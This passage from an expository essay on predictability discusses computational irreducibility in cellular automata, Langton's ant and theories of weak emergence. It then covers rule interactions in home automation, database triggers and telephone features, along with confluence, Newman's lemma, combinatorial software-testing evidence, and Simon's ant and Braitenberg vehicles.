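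Israeli and Goldenfeld presented this as a case of an irreducible system with a predictable coarse description. They called Rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, which is a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. They did not know whether Rule 146 is irreducible. To show that less trivial cases are possible, they imagined cells that each hold a letter, which follows Rule 110, and a digit, which follows Rule 128. Anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. The example proves that such cases are possible, but only by running an easy program beside a hard one.

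In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) calls Wolfram's message misleading, because unpredictability depends on the level of description. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but the gas as a whole obeys the simple law pV = nRT, which relates its pressure, volume, amount and temperature. Sornette concludes that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects our failure to identify the right variables.

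The way we represent a problem can make it look harder. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn cites work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with predictable rules and built an equivalent version that appeared irreducible. But Sornette's conclusion is too broad, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems have no large shortcut, whatever variables we choose. A coarser description also answers a different question. It can give the pressure in a room without tracking individual molecules, but it may leave out the single bit that determines whether a program opens a valve.

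### Simple rules that combine into a hard one

In their search among the elementary rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld never found a simple rule with a complicated coarse version. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, an October preprint, describes an arrangement in which the larger scale is the complicated one. It uses three rules, each of which soon settles into a frozen or repeating pattern when it runs alone:

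- Rule 36 makes a cell black only if both neighbours are the opposite colour to the cell.
- Rule 37 does the same, and also makes a cell black if it and both neighbours are white.
- Rule 5 makes a cell black only if both neighbours are white.

Noronha assigns these rules to the cells in turn, so that every third cell follows the same rule. The block 100 stands for a 0 of Rule 110 and 000 stands for a 1. Three steps of the mixture then give exactly one step of Rule 110. In a row made up entirely of 1s, for example, every block changes like this:

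```
rule       36   37   5
start       0    0   0     stands for 1
step 1      0    1   1
step 2      1    0   0
step 3      1    0   0     stands for 0
```

Rule 110 also turns 111 into 0. The mixture can therefore carry out any computation that Rule 110 can, using three times as many cells and steps. Because this factor of three is fixed, predicting the mixture is as hard as predicting Rule 110. Someone could predict each of the three rules perfectly on its own and still have no fast way to predict the mixture.

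This also does not depend on a carefully prepared start. Noronha ran the mixture from random starting rows of at least 256 blocks, joined end to end. About 91 to 100 per cent of the runs settled into Rule 110, depending on the length of the row.

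## Patterns that emerge without being written in the rules

Noronha's mixture behaves like Rule 110, although none of its three rules is Rule 110. People call such behaviour *emergent*, meaning roughly that a whole system does something that nobody wrote into the rules for its parts. Some emergent patterns are hard to predict, as the word suggests, but others make prediction easier.

### A glider and an ant

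The glider in the Game of Life has five live cells. After four generations it has the same shape again, one cell further down and to the right.

```
. # . .      . . . .      . . . .      . . . .      . . . .
. . # .      # . # .      . . # .      . # . .      . . # .
# # # .      . # # .      # . # .      . . # #      . . . #
. . . .      . # . .      . # # .      . # # .      . # # #
gen. 0       gen. 1       gen. 2       gen. 3       gen. 4
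```

The glider moves even though the cells stay in place and only switch on and off. Only one of the five cells that were live at the start is live in generation 4, and it was dead in generation 3.

Christopher Langton's ant, which he introduced in 1986, is a marker on an endless grid of white and black cells. It has two rules:

- On a white cell, turn right, make the cell black and move forward one cell.
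- On a black cell, turn left, make the cell white and move forward one cell.

On a white grid, the ant's first four moves take it round a small square and back to its starting cell, which is now black, so it turns left for the first time. Its early patterns are symmetrical, but it soon starts to wander, apparently at random. According to Boon's *How fast does Langton's ant move?*, the ant starts to build a "highway" after 9,977 steps. It keeps repeating the same 104 moves, and each round takes it two cells sideways and two cells up or down, leaving a patterned diagonal strip.

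In experiments, the highway appears whenever the ant starts on a grid with finitely many black cells, but nobody seems to have proved that it must. Tokarz (2018), in *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight*, noted the lack of a proof, and *Sideways on the highways* (2025) still calls the claim a conjecture. Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved a weaker result in 1992, that the ant's path is unbounded from any starting grid.

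If the ant stayed in a bounded region forever, it would eventually visit only cells that it returns to infinitely often. It would never again visit the cell above or the cell to the right of the rightmost cell in the top row of these. It would therefore have to enter that rightmost cell from the left and leave downward, which is a right turn, or enter from below and leave to the left, which is a left turn.

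The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. If we divide the squares into two sets, like the light and dark squares of a chessboard, horizontal moves always end in one set and vertical moves in the other. The ant therefore always enters the corner in the same way and makes the same turn there. But the corner changes colour on every visit, so the ant must alternate between right and left turns there. This is a contradiction, so the ant must eventually leave any bounded region.

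A proof of the highway conjecture would be much more useful for prediction. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles point out in *Complexity of Langton's Ant* (2002) that it would make every question about the ant decidable for starting patterns with finitely many black cells. We could run the ant until the highway appeared and then calculate the rest, but no such method exists for Life.

Langton's ant is a poor guide to similar programs. Tokarz let the ant go straight ahead at regular intervals, so the argument about the corner no longer applied, and most of these ants fell into oscillating patterns. *Sideways on the highways* reports that some ants with more than two colours have infinitely many different highways, while others build a highway from only some finite starting patterns.

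### Strong and weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau has given an influential account of emergence in systems like these. He starts from the ideas that emergent things depend on their parts and that they are also in some way autonomous from them. The problem is to explain how both can be true.

In *strong emergence*, the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic" and found little sign that scientists used the idea. Its defenders at the time all cited the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about 25 years old.

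Strong emergence isn't needed to explain anything that happens in Life. A *glider gun* is a pattern that keeps producing gliders, and one that fires every 46 generations can make a distant cell switch on at the same interval. At every step, the cell's own state and those of its eight neighbours determine its next state, so the gun's influence on it is just the combined effect of many small influences between neighbouring cells.

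*Weak emergence* requires no extra powers. Bedau defined it in three ways:

- In 1997, he called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it is possible to derive it from the rules for the parts, the starting state and any later input, but only by simulation.
- In 2003, Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, added that the property must be of a kind that no part could have. Motion in Life qualifies because cells cannot move. A weight of two kilograms does not, because the parts have weight too.
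- In 2008, in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, he wrote about explanations instead of derivations. A property is weakly emergent if no true, complete and accurate explanation of how it comes about can avoid "crawling the causal web", which means following every small cause and effect.

Thorén and Gerlee (2010) report in *Weak Emergence and Complexity* that Bedau considered the last two versions essentially equivalent. The table applies all three versions to a glider, the highway and a plain average.

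| Is it weakly emergent? | 1997 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a lone glider will be in generation 4,000,000 | No, because four generations are enough to work it out | No, for the same reason | No, unless a "complete" explanation has to include every step |
| When the ant will start its highway on a white grid | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
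| The average value of the cells in a large square at generation 600 of the R-pentomino, with live cells as 1 and dead cells as 0 | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Probably not, because a single cell has a value too | Probably not, if the 2003 condition still applies |

An average of numbers that a program has already stored fails every version, because there is nothing to simulate.

The words "as far as anyone knows" are needed because the definitions concern which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If somebody found a shortcut for the ant, we would learn that the start of its highway was never weakly emergent. If somebody proved the highway conjecture, we would know without running the ant that it eventually builds a highway, but we might still need to run it to find out when. Bedau admitted that he had no proof that his own examples lack shortcuts, and he relied on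 empirical evidence instead.

We can predict what a lone glider will do, but usually not whether a random starting pattern will produce one. Bedau showed one random starting pattern that had produced a glider by generation 26 and another that had produced none by generation 115.

### What "only by simulation" requires

Bedau's main example is that the R-pentomino stops growing. Running it for 1,103 generations does not establish this, because we also have to argue that what is left will never start growing again. No simulation could show this for every later generation, so the derivation combines simulation with ordinary reasoning. The definition can allow for this if it requires only that every derivation include a long simulation.

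This definition, like definitions of irreducibility, has to exclude stored answers, such as the derivation "Every R-pentomino stops growing, and this is an R-pentomino, so it will stop growing".

What counts as a simulation also depends on how we define a part and a step. In Life, these are obviously the cell and the generation. A weather programmer has to choose how finely to divide the air and the time, and a property might need simulation with one choice but not with another. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels, though he thinks the right choice is usually obvious.

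Thorén and Gerlee raise a more serious problem for the 2008 version. If an explanation must be true, complete and accurate and must follow every cause, then only the full sequence of steps qualifies for any system. Even the lone glider would then be weakly emergent. To avoid this, Bedau has to allow incomplete explanations and specify how much they may omit.

### Whether emergence is in the system or the observer

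In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), the philosopher Jessica Wilson holds that an emergent thing must depend on its parts and also be distinct from them, with effects of its own. She has objected that Bedau's definition does not guarantee the second condition. In passages quoted in Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson argues that derivability concerns what we can know. A pattern we can derive only by simulation may still be nothing more than its parts.

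Bedau replies that the need to simulate does not come from human limitations, because even an imaginary calculator with unlimited speed and perfect accuracy would have to go through the steps, though it might finish them in an instant.

Bedau also distinguishes two ways Life might produce a stream of six gliders. A glider gun might fire them, or a messy pattern might happen to emit six in a row. The gun would fire six more if something destroyed the first six, and many other arrangements of cells would also work as guns. Bedau concludes that the gun is an objective large-scale structure, whereas the messy pattern's stream is just an effect of the details. But his argument is partly circular. He says an altered gun would still produce gliders provided it was still a gun, and we could equally say the messy pattern would still emit its gliders provided we left the relevant part alone. The more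 useful difference is that we can predict that the gun will fire a seventh glider.

Berenstain tries to answer Wilson by adding the condition that the state must be *compressible*, meaning that it has a description shorter than a full list of its cells. She wants to exclude random-looking states, which Bedau's definition lets in although they contain no pattern. Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. A full list takes 144 bits, and she says that listing only the black cells takes 29. That figure is wrong, because identifying each black cell takes about 7 bits, or about 200 for all 28. The grid is still compressible, because there are only about 2⁹⁹ ways to place 28 black cells, so we could number them and identify this one with about 99 bits.

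The new condition also excludes less than she intends. The instruction "run the R-pentomino for 600 generations" exactly describes the messy-looking debris at generation 600, and is much shorter than a list of cells. Thorén and Gerlee make the same point about the Mandelbrot set, an intricate figure that a very short program can draw.

Wilson and Bedau can both be right about the glider gun. Whether a shortcut exists is an objective matter, like whether any fraction equals the square root of 2, but the gun can still be nothing more than its cells, as Bedau writes. Only the existence of a shortcut matters for prediction.

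### Emergence as surprise

In *Design, Observation, Surprise! A Test of Emergence* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère made a rival proposal that tied emergence to the surprise of an observer who knows how the system was designed. This fits research practice in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike programs. Thorén and Gerlee describe much of that research as a search for surprising behaviour, in which systems that behave in obvious ways often get little attention. Bedau set the proposal aside because it is subjective.

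If emergence just meant surprise, it would depend on what the observer already knew. The highway may astonish someone who has just learned the ant's two rules, but not someone who has read about it, so the same 104 moves would be emergent only for the first person. Turing's hurried mistakes about his circuits would also count as emergence.

A better version would count a pattern as surprising only if someone who knows both the rules and the outcome still cannot see how the rules produce it. The glider stops being surprising once someone has worked through its four generations. The highway remains surprising because nobody can explain why it starts after 9,977 steps except by running the ant. This version sorts the examples much as Bedau's does, but it depends on which shortcuts people know about rather than, as in his, which ones exist.

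McKenzie (2025) avoids the problem in *Emergence* by defining emergence as novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not, however well physicists understand why. McKenzie writes that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. In Life it seems to be neither. The lone glider has a property that no cell has, yet anyone can predict its behaviour. The state of one particular cell at generation 600 of the R-pentomino is hard to predict, but a cell being live or dead is not novel.

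### Using patterns to predict

Someone who recognises a glider 1,000 cells away along the diagonal can predict that it will arrive in 4,000 generations, without computing any cells. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed such patterns in "Real Patterns" (1991). On Berenstain's account of his view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every cell. Dennett accepted that a short description may contain errors, and that the amount of error we should tolerate depends on what we want the description for. Two people can therefore find different patterns in the same data.

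Berenstain thinks this makes reality depend too much on our interests. She prefers the view of James Ladyman and Don Ross, who also require a real pattern to extend to cases nobody has observed yet. This requirement is the one that matters for prediction, whatever it implies about reality. Many curves fit a share's past prices, for example, but an analyst wants one that will also fit next month's.

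The glider's forecast position will be wrong if something gets in its way. Influence in Life travels at most one cell per generation, so we could rule this out by checking that no other cells are live within about 4,000 cells of the glider's destination. On a crowded grid, we would have to accept some risk of error or go back to simulating cells.

Other forecasts describe what usually happens. Bedau tried two variants of Life in which a cell is born or survives only if it has exactly the required number of live neighbours, which is three in one variant and two in the other. With three, he found that patterns soon shrink to a few small stable or repeating ones. With two, almost every start grows into a constantly changing mess that spreads across the grid. We can predict this without knowing the starting pattern in detail, though we would need a simulation to find the state of a particular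 cell. There are exceptions, such as a single live cell, which dies at once under either rule.

Thorén and Gerlee saw a conflict between weak emergence, which rules out shortcuts, and patterns like gliders, which provide them. They suggest that what emerges is the set of rules gliders follow, including what happens when two collide. Two gliders may destroy each other or produce a new one, depending on how they meet. Someone has to simulate each kind of collision once, but can then predict every later collision of that kind, as long as nothing else is close enough to interfere.

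## How rules interact within one program

The outcome when two gliders meet depends on both of them, and the rules of an ordinary program can combine in the same way. A *rule interaction* is behaviour that a set of rules produces together but no single rule produces alone. Home systems that control lights, locks and heating are prone to rule interactions because their owners usually add rules one at a time, each for its own purpose.

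*SHACR* (2026), a preprint about these systems, divides each rule into a trigger, a condition and an action. The trigger is an event, such as motion in the hall. The condition is a further test, such as whether the house is in night mode, and the action is the command that follows. Suppose a house has two rules:

- When the last person leaves, switch off all the lights.
- When the last person leaves and it is dark outside, switch on the hall light.

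A home automation program might have one rule that switches everything off to save electricity and another that switches on the hall light to discourage burglars. When the last person leaves on a winter evening, both rules fire. The hall stays lit if the program switches on the light last, but otherwise the house ends up completely dark. The rules don't specify an order, so the owner cannot tell from them which will happen.

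Now suppose the owner comes home to a dark house and rewrites both rules to make them more reliable:

- When a light comes on and nobody is home, switch it off.
- When the hall light goes off, nobody is home and it is dark outside, switch it on.

The two rules each work well alone, but together they trigger each other, so the hall light flashes until somebody comes home or the sun rises. This loop requires only the program's own record of the light. Other loops can involve the outside world, as when a heater warms the room that its thermostat measures.

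Some interactions require more than two rules. *SHACR* gives the example of three rules for an apartment entrance that all depend on the same sensor. One of them sets a virtual flag (a stored value, not a physical device) when somebody is present. Together, the three rules leave the apartment unsecured, although none of them looks wrong when read alone.

The number of groups that might interact grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, which gives these figures for 100 rules:

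| Rules in a group | Possible groups among 100 rules |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 |
| 6 | 1,192,052,400 |

Someone who checked one group of rules a minute, 40 hours a week, would need about two weeks to check every pair and more than a year to check every triple. Somebody has to find the harmful groups, even though most groups are harmless, since a rule about the garage door seldom affects one about the bathroom fan.

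### Termination and confluence

In computer science, a set of rules *terminates* if, from every starting state, the rules eventually stop firing. It is *confluent* if it reaches the same final state whatever order the rules fire in. The flashing light is a failure of termination, and the dark house is a failure of confluence.

A home controller that fires its rules in a fixed order is deterministic, even if the rules are not confluent. But the owner may not know the order, and the manufacturer may change it. If the rules are confluent, the owner can predict the final state without knowing the order.

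Trying every order is impractical, since ten rules that each fire once can fire in 3,628,800 orders. The British mathematician Max Newman proved in 1942 that a much smaller check is enough if the rules are known to terminate. A set of rules is *locally confluent* if, whenever two different steps are possible from the same state, the two resulting states can still lead to a common state. *Newman's lemma* is that a set of rules that terminates and is locally confluent is also confluent.

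To see why, suppose that some state can lead to two different final states, X and Y. Let X₁ and Y₁ be the states after the first step of each run. By local confluence, X₁ and Y₁ can both lead to a common state, and because the rules terminate, that state leads to some final state Z. X₁ can therefore lead to both X and Z, and Y₁ to both Y and Z. Since X and Y differ, Z must differ from at least one of them, so X₁ or Y₁ can also lead to two different final states. The same argument applies to that state and can be repeated without end, so the rules could run forever, which contradicts the assumption that they terminate.

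The lemma fails without that assumption. Here is a program with four states, in which the arrows show the possible steps:

```
X  <---  P  <--->  Q  --->  Y
```

From P the program can go to X or Q, and Q can lead back through P to X, so both choices can still end at X. Likewise, from Q the program can go to Y or P, and P can lead back through Q to Y. The program is therefore locally confluent, but a run that starts at P can end in either X or Y.

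For some kinds of rules, we can establish local confluence for every state by checking only a few cases. Consider two rules that rewrite strings of letters by replacing BA with AB and CB with BC. Every step puts two neighbouring letters into alphabetical order, which reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by one, so the rules terminate. If the rules apply in separate parts of a string, it makes no difference which fires first. The only difficulty arises when they overlap, and they can overlap only in CBA, where both need the B:

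```
CBA  ->  BCA    no rule applies
CBA  ->  CAB    no rule applies
```

The two results are different and neither can change again, so the rules are not confluent. Suppose we add a rule that replaces CA with AC:

```
CBA  ->  BCA  ->  BAC  ->  ABC
CBA  ->  CAB  ->  ACB  ->  ABC
```

The new rule also reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order, and it creates no new overlaps. The rules are therefore locally confluent, and by Newman's lemma they sort any string of As, Bs and Cs into the same final order. Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix turned this check of overlapping pairs into a general method in 1970.

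The method doesn't require checking triples of rules, but it does require a proof of termination. Termination was easy to prove for the sorting rules, but no procedure can decide it for every set of string rules, because such rules can simulate any Turing machine.

Wikipedia's *Confluence (abstract rewriting)* explains that some sets of equations can be converted into rules that terminate and are confluent. A computer can then test whether two expressions are equal by applying the rules to both, in any order, and comparing the results.

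### Checking database rules before they run

Databases can also store rules that react to changes in the data. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* (Lee and Ling, 1999) gives an example with two such rules. One raises an employee's salary whenever the employee's allowance goes up, and the other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. A single pay rise for someone in that department therefore sets off an endless series of rises. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes a 1995 remark by Aiken and colleagues that the behaviour of such rules "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer".

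In 1992, Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein published a way to look for these problems in a database system called Starburst. To test for termination, they draw a graph with a point for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the first may trigger the second. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the rules must terminate. The salary rule and the allowance rule have arrows in both directions, so they fail the test.

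The usual test for confluence is whether each pair of rules *commutes*, meaning that firing them in either order gives the same result. Two rules commute if neither can change whether the other fires or what it does. If every pair commutes, we can turn any order into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring rules, without changing the final state. So if all 4,950 pairs among 100 rules commute, the rules are confluent, and there is no need to check the 161,700 triples.

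The 1992 test is *conservative*. It never passes a set of rules that could run forever or end in different states, but it also fails many harmless sets. This happens because it compares only which data each rule reads and changes, without working out whether the conditions can hold together. In 1994 Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, showed the effect with rules for a bank:

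| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **bad-account** | An account has a balance below 500 and an interest rate above 0% | Set its rate to 0% |
| **raise-rate** | An account has a rate above 1% and below 2% | Set its rate to 2% |
| **SF-bonus** | More than 1,000 customers live in San Francisco | Add one percentage point to the rate of their accounts with a balance above 5,000 and a rate below 3% |

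Bad-account and raise-rate both read and change the interest rate, so the 1992 test draws an arrow from each rule to the other and cannot show that they terminate. But bad-account sets the rate to 0%, and raise-rate applies only to rates between 1% and 2%, so bad-account can never trigger raise-rate. Baralis and Widom's method detects such contradictions by combining one rule's action with the other's condition. It then removes the arrow from bad-account to raise-rate, which breaks the loop and proves that the rules terminate.

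Bad-account and SF-bonus also fail the older test for commuting, because both change interest rates. The improved method shows that they commute, since no account can have a balance both below 500 and above 5,000.

Even the improved method is conservative. Suppose an account has a balance of 300 and a rate of 1.5%. If bad-account fires first, the rate drops to 0%. If raise-rate fires first, the rate rises to 2%, and bad-account then reduces it to 0%. The account ends in the same state either way, but the method does not count the rules as commuting, because each can affect whether the other applies. The weaker condition in Newman's lemma covers this case, since it requires only that both orders eventually lead to the same state.

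Lee and Ling studied rules that can trigger themselves only a limited number of times. In their example, whenever the database receives a pair (X, Y) with X = 1, a rule inserts the pair (Y, 0). Because the rule can trigger itself, every earlier method failed to prove that it terminates. Lee and Ling wrote out the conditions for each successive firing. The first firing requires X = 1 and inserts (Y, 0). The second requires Y = 1 and inserts (0, 0). A third would require 0 = 1, so the rule must stop.

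These tests cannot be made perfect. Lee and Ling note that termination is undecidable for database rules in general, so any test that always finishes and never passes a set of rules that could run forever must fail some sets that always terminate. The analyser that looked for file deletions likewise had to output "unknown" for some harmless programs. A set of rules can also pass the tests and still be unsafe. The three rules at the apartment entrance might terminate and be confluent, and they would then leave the apartment unsecured every time.

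### Telephone features and the XCON expert system

Telephone companies ran into rule interactions on a large scale. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a *feature* as an addition to what a system does, usually with a coherent purpose. Features became possible in telephone networks in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches. When one feature changes how another behaves, the telephone industry calls it *feature interaction*.

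*Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) reviews a decade of research on features that conflict when combined. Different developers usually write the features at different times and test each one in isolation. In a telephone network, for example, call waiting alerts a customer to a second call during a conversation, and call forwarding sends calls to another number when the line is busy. If a customer has both features, the network cannot both alert the customer to a second call and forward it.

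Other interactions involve several customers. Suppose Alice has a feature that blocks calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, the network either connects her to Carol despite her block or ignores Bob's forwarding. Someone who checked only Alice's features would not find the problem, and the two features may operate in different parts of the network.

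Calder and colleagues describe a common way to define such failures. Feature F₁ has a property φ₁ when it runs alone, and F₂ has φ₂. The features interact if a system containing both lacks φ₁ or φ₂. In the example, φ₁ is that Alice's phone never reaches Carol, and φ₂ is that calls to Bob go to Carol when he is busy. A fixed priority order would make the outcome predictable but would still fail one customer. Confluence doesn't help either, because no final state satisfies both customers.

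The review found many methods but little evidence of how well they worked. It lists seventeen techniques from software engineering, only four of which had been tried at industrial scale. Several of them begin with *filtering*, a low-effort step that discards unlikely combinations so that people can focus on the rest. Researchers who used mathematical models had found real ambiguities in features, but most published results were still proofs of concept. Most of these models had too many states to check completely, so researchers examined only part of the behaviour.

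Other researchers tried to detect interactions while the network was running. In one design, a *feature manager* detects events that more than one feature tries to handle, tries out possible responses, and chooses one by priority. Some managers rely on a table with an entry for every pair of features, so 100 features need 4,950 entries. Many of the systems simply end the call when they find a conflict. Calder and colleagues ask whether this is so bad, since a single call is cheap and the callers will at most be annoyed. But a program that controls a front-door lock has no equally harmless way to stop when it finds a conflict.

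Rule interactions also make a program harder to change. XCON was an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' knowledge written as rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used it in the 1980s to check computer orders and work out how the parts fit together. It grew from several hundred rules to several thousand, and engineers had to keep revising them as the company released new products.

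XCON's rules were written in the language OPS5. When several rules could fire, OPS5 gave priority to those that matched the most recent data and, after that, to those with more specific conditions. A new rule could therefore fire in place of an old one that nobody had edited. Suppose one rule puts every disk controller in the first free slot, and an engineer adds a more specific rule that puts one new model in the last slot. A third rule that relies on the first slot being full may then go wrong, but only for orders that include the new model. To foresee the problem, the engineer would have to know about the third rule, whose text might not mention disk controllers.

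Baralis and Widom knew of little work on analysing the rules of traditional expert systems written in OPS5 and similar languages. They thought predicting termination and confluence mattered less in those systems than in databases.

### How many conditions it takes to trigger a fault

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that real faults usually depend on very few settings at once. This makes testing more practical than the number of possible combinations suggests. They give the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, which has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, while most budgets allow a few hundred tests.

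Researchers analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large scientific data system at NASA and compared them with earlier studies of other software. They counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails when its power is on "High" and its timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two.

| Software | What the study examined | Conditions needed |
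|---|---|---|
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | Six at most |
| Recalled medical devices | 109 recalls over 15 years | One or two in 97 per cent of cases, four at most |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache server | Reports in bug databases | One or two in more than 70 per cent of cases, six at most |
| Planning software on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 | Faults that tests of all pairs of inputs could find | One or two for over 80 per cent of some planning faults, but for only about half of the faults in two other components |

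A single condition was enough to cause some famous failures. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity, which was greater than Ariane 4's, caused a number conversion to fail. On the warship USS *Yorktown*, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that brought down the ship's network.

If no fault needs more than four conditions, testing every combination of four settings will find them all, provided each input has only a few possible values. The device with 20 inputs has 4,845 groups of four inputs, each with 10,000 settings, which makes 48,450,000 combinations. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 combinations at once. In theory 10,000 tests might be enough, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be needed in practice. Covering only every combination of two settings takes 180 tests with one tool they cite.

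The same idea works for switching rules on and off. Ten tests are enough to try every pair among 100 rules in all four combinations of on and off. In one test, every rule is off. Each rule is on in five of the other nine tests, and no two rules have the same five, which is possible because there are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine. Any two of these sets must overlap, so both rules are on together at least once. Each set also contains a test that the other lacks, so each rule is on at least once while the other is off. The number of pairs is therefore no longer an obstacle, but the tests will reveal a fault only if the right events happen and somebody recognises the wrong result.

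Testing only pairs of factors can still miss many faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise testing could identify between 50 and 97 per cent of faults in various studies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that no failure involved more than six factors in thousands of failure reports.

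These findings are consistent with the large numbers in the table of groups, because the table counts all the combinations that exist, while the studies count only those that caused trouble. Most faults plausibly involve few factors, since programmers usually give a rule a few conditions and most rules are unrelated. The faults in the house also fit this pattern. The hall light starts flashing when three conditions hold: nobody is home, it is dark, and somebody or something has switched the light.

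### What the fault data cannot show about rare combinations

The studies could count only faults that somebody had noticed, reported and understood. Suppose each condition holds in one run out of ten, independently of the others. A fault that needs two conditions will appear about once in every hundred runs, and a fault that needs ten will appear about once in every ten billion. Even if a program contained equal numbers of both kinds, almost all the bug reports would concern the faults that need two conditions. But if people run the program a billion times a day, each fault that needs ten conditions will occur about once every ten days, and an attacker who has found the right combination can trigger it deliberately.

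Missing information may also hide the harder cases. The medical study began with 342 recalls but could use only 109, because the reports on the other 233 did not contain enough detail to show how many conditions were needed to cause the failure. Nobody knows whether those 233 were similar to the 109. Failures that depend on an unusual combination of conditions are harder to reproduce, so they may be more common among the reports with little detail.

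Small samples also leave room for exceptions. If none of 329 reports involved more than six conditions, the true proportion of such reports that do could still be almost 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence from six studies "certainly not conclusive", and notes that in one of them the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) acknowledge in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* that nobody can know in advance how many conditions are needed to trigger every fault in a system.

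Two findings make it less likely that programs contain many undiscovered complicated faults. Kuhn and colleagues found that faults in development projects were harder to trigger than those that survived in finished products, although they might have expected the surviving faults to need rarer combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in multiple studies, testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This is better evidence than bug reports because exhaustive testing includes even the rarest combinations. But it comes only from programs with few enough inputs to test exhaustively, which have the fewest opportunities for complicated interactions.

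There is even less evidence about interactions between features. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, a position paper, argues that researchers know too little about which kinds occur in real systems, despite years of work on detecting them. Kuhn and colleagues counted conditions on inputs, and one condition may involve many rules. For example, an unusually high velocity may affect every part of a program that uses the velocity.

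The count also leaves out order. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, whose critical processes blocked one another after a complicated series of events. Twenty events that each happen once can occur in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so a test that sets every input correctly may still run the events in the wrong order. In Minsky's example of interacting procedures, the program misread "Dick has a chain" only if that sentence came before the one about John's chain.

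## How surroundings, other programs and predictions change behaviour

The order in which events reach a program depends on its surroundings, which its text does not describe. Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, illustrated this with an ant walking home across a beach. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he suggests that a friend shown an unlabelled sketch of the ant's crooked path might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope. But the ant angled right only to ease its climb up a small dune, and later went round a pebble. Simon concluded, in a passage quoted in Syscoi's *Simon’s ant & system complexity* (2020), that the ant is "quite simple" and that its behaviour looks complex largely because the beach is complex.

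Suppose an ant's whole program is to head for the nest and, whenever something blocks the way, turn right until the way is clear. On a smooth tray the ant would walk in a straight line, but on a beach it might make a hundred turns. Someone who has read the program still needs a map of the ground to predict the ant's path.

The earlier formula for a deterministic program, s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)), leaves out the ground. Let e(t) be the state of the surroundings, including the ant's position, and o(t) the program's output, which here is a movement. Then

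e(t+1) = G(e(t), o(t))

and the next input, i(t+1), depends on e(t+1). This is a *feedback loop*: the program's outputs change its surroundings, which then change its inputs. The program's text gives F but not G, and the path depends on both.

### Tortoises and vehicles

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built robots known as "tortoises" in the late 1940s. Each had a light sensor, a touch switch and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. In the dark the steering motor kept turning, so the tortoise wandered. A moderate light stopped the steering motor, and the tortoise headed for the light. According to Man Without Qualities' *Models of Environment* (2016), Herbert Simon acknowledged in 1956 that his own account of decision-making resembled these robots.

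The tortoise also had a small lamp that was lit only while the steering motor was turning. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection stopped the steering, which put the lamp out. With the reflection gone, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. The tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the mirror, although nothing in its circuit was designed for mirrors.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality* describes them as nothing but sensors, motors and wiring. They were thought experiments, but Shalizi notes in a review of the book that people had built very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

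A vehicle has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Each sensor controls one wheel, whose speed equals the sensor's reading. A lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4.

- With *uncrossed* wires, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. The left wheel turns at 6 and the right wheel at 4, so the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light gets weaker.
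- With *crossed* wires, each sensor drives the opposite wheel. The left wheel turns at 4 and the right wheel at 6, so the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. Its readings rise as it approaches, and it hits the lamp at speed.

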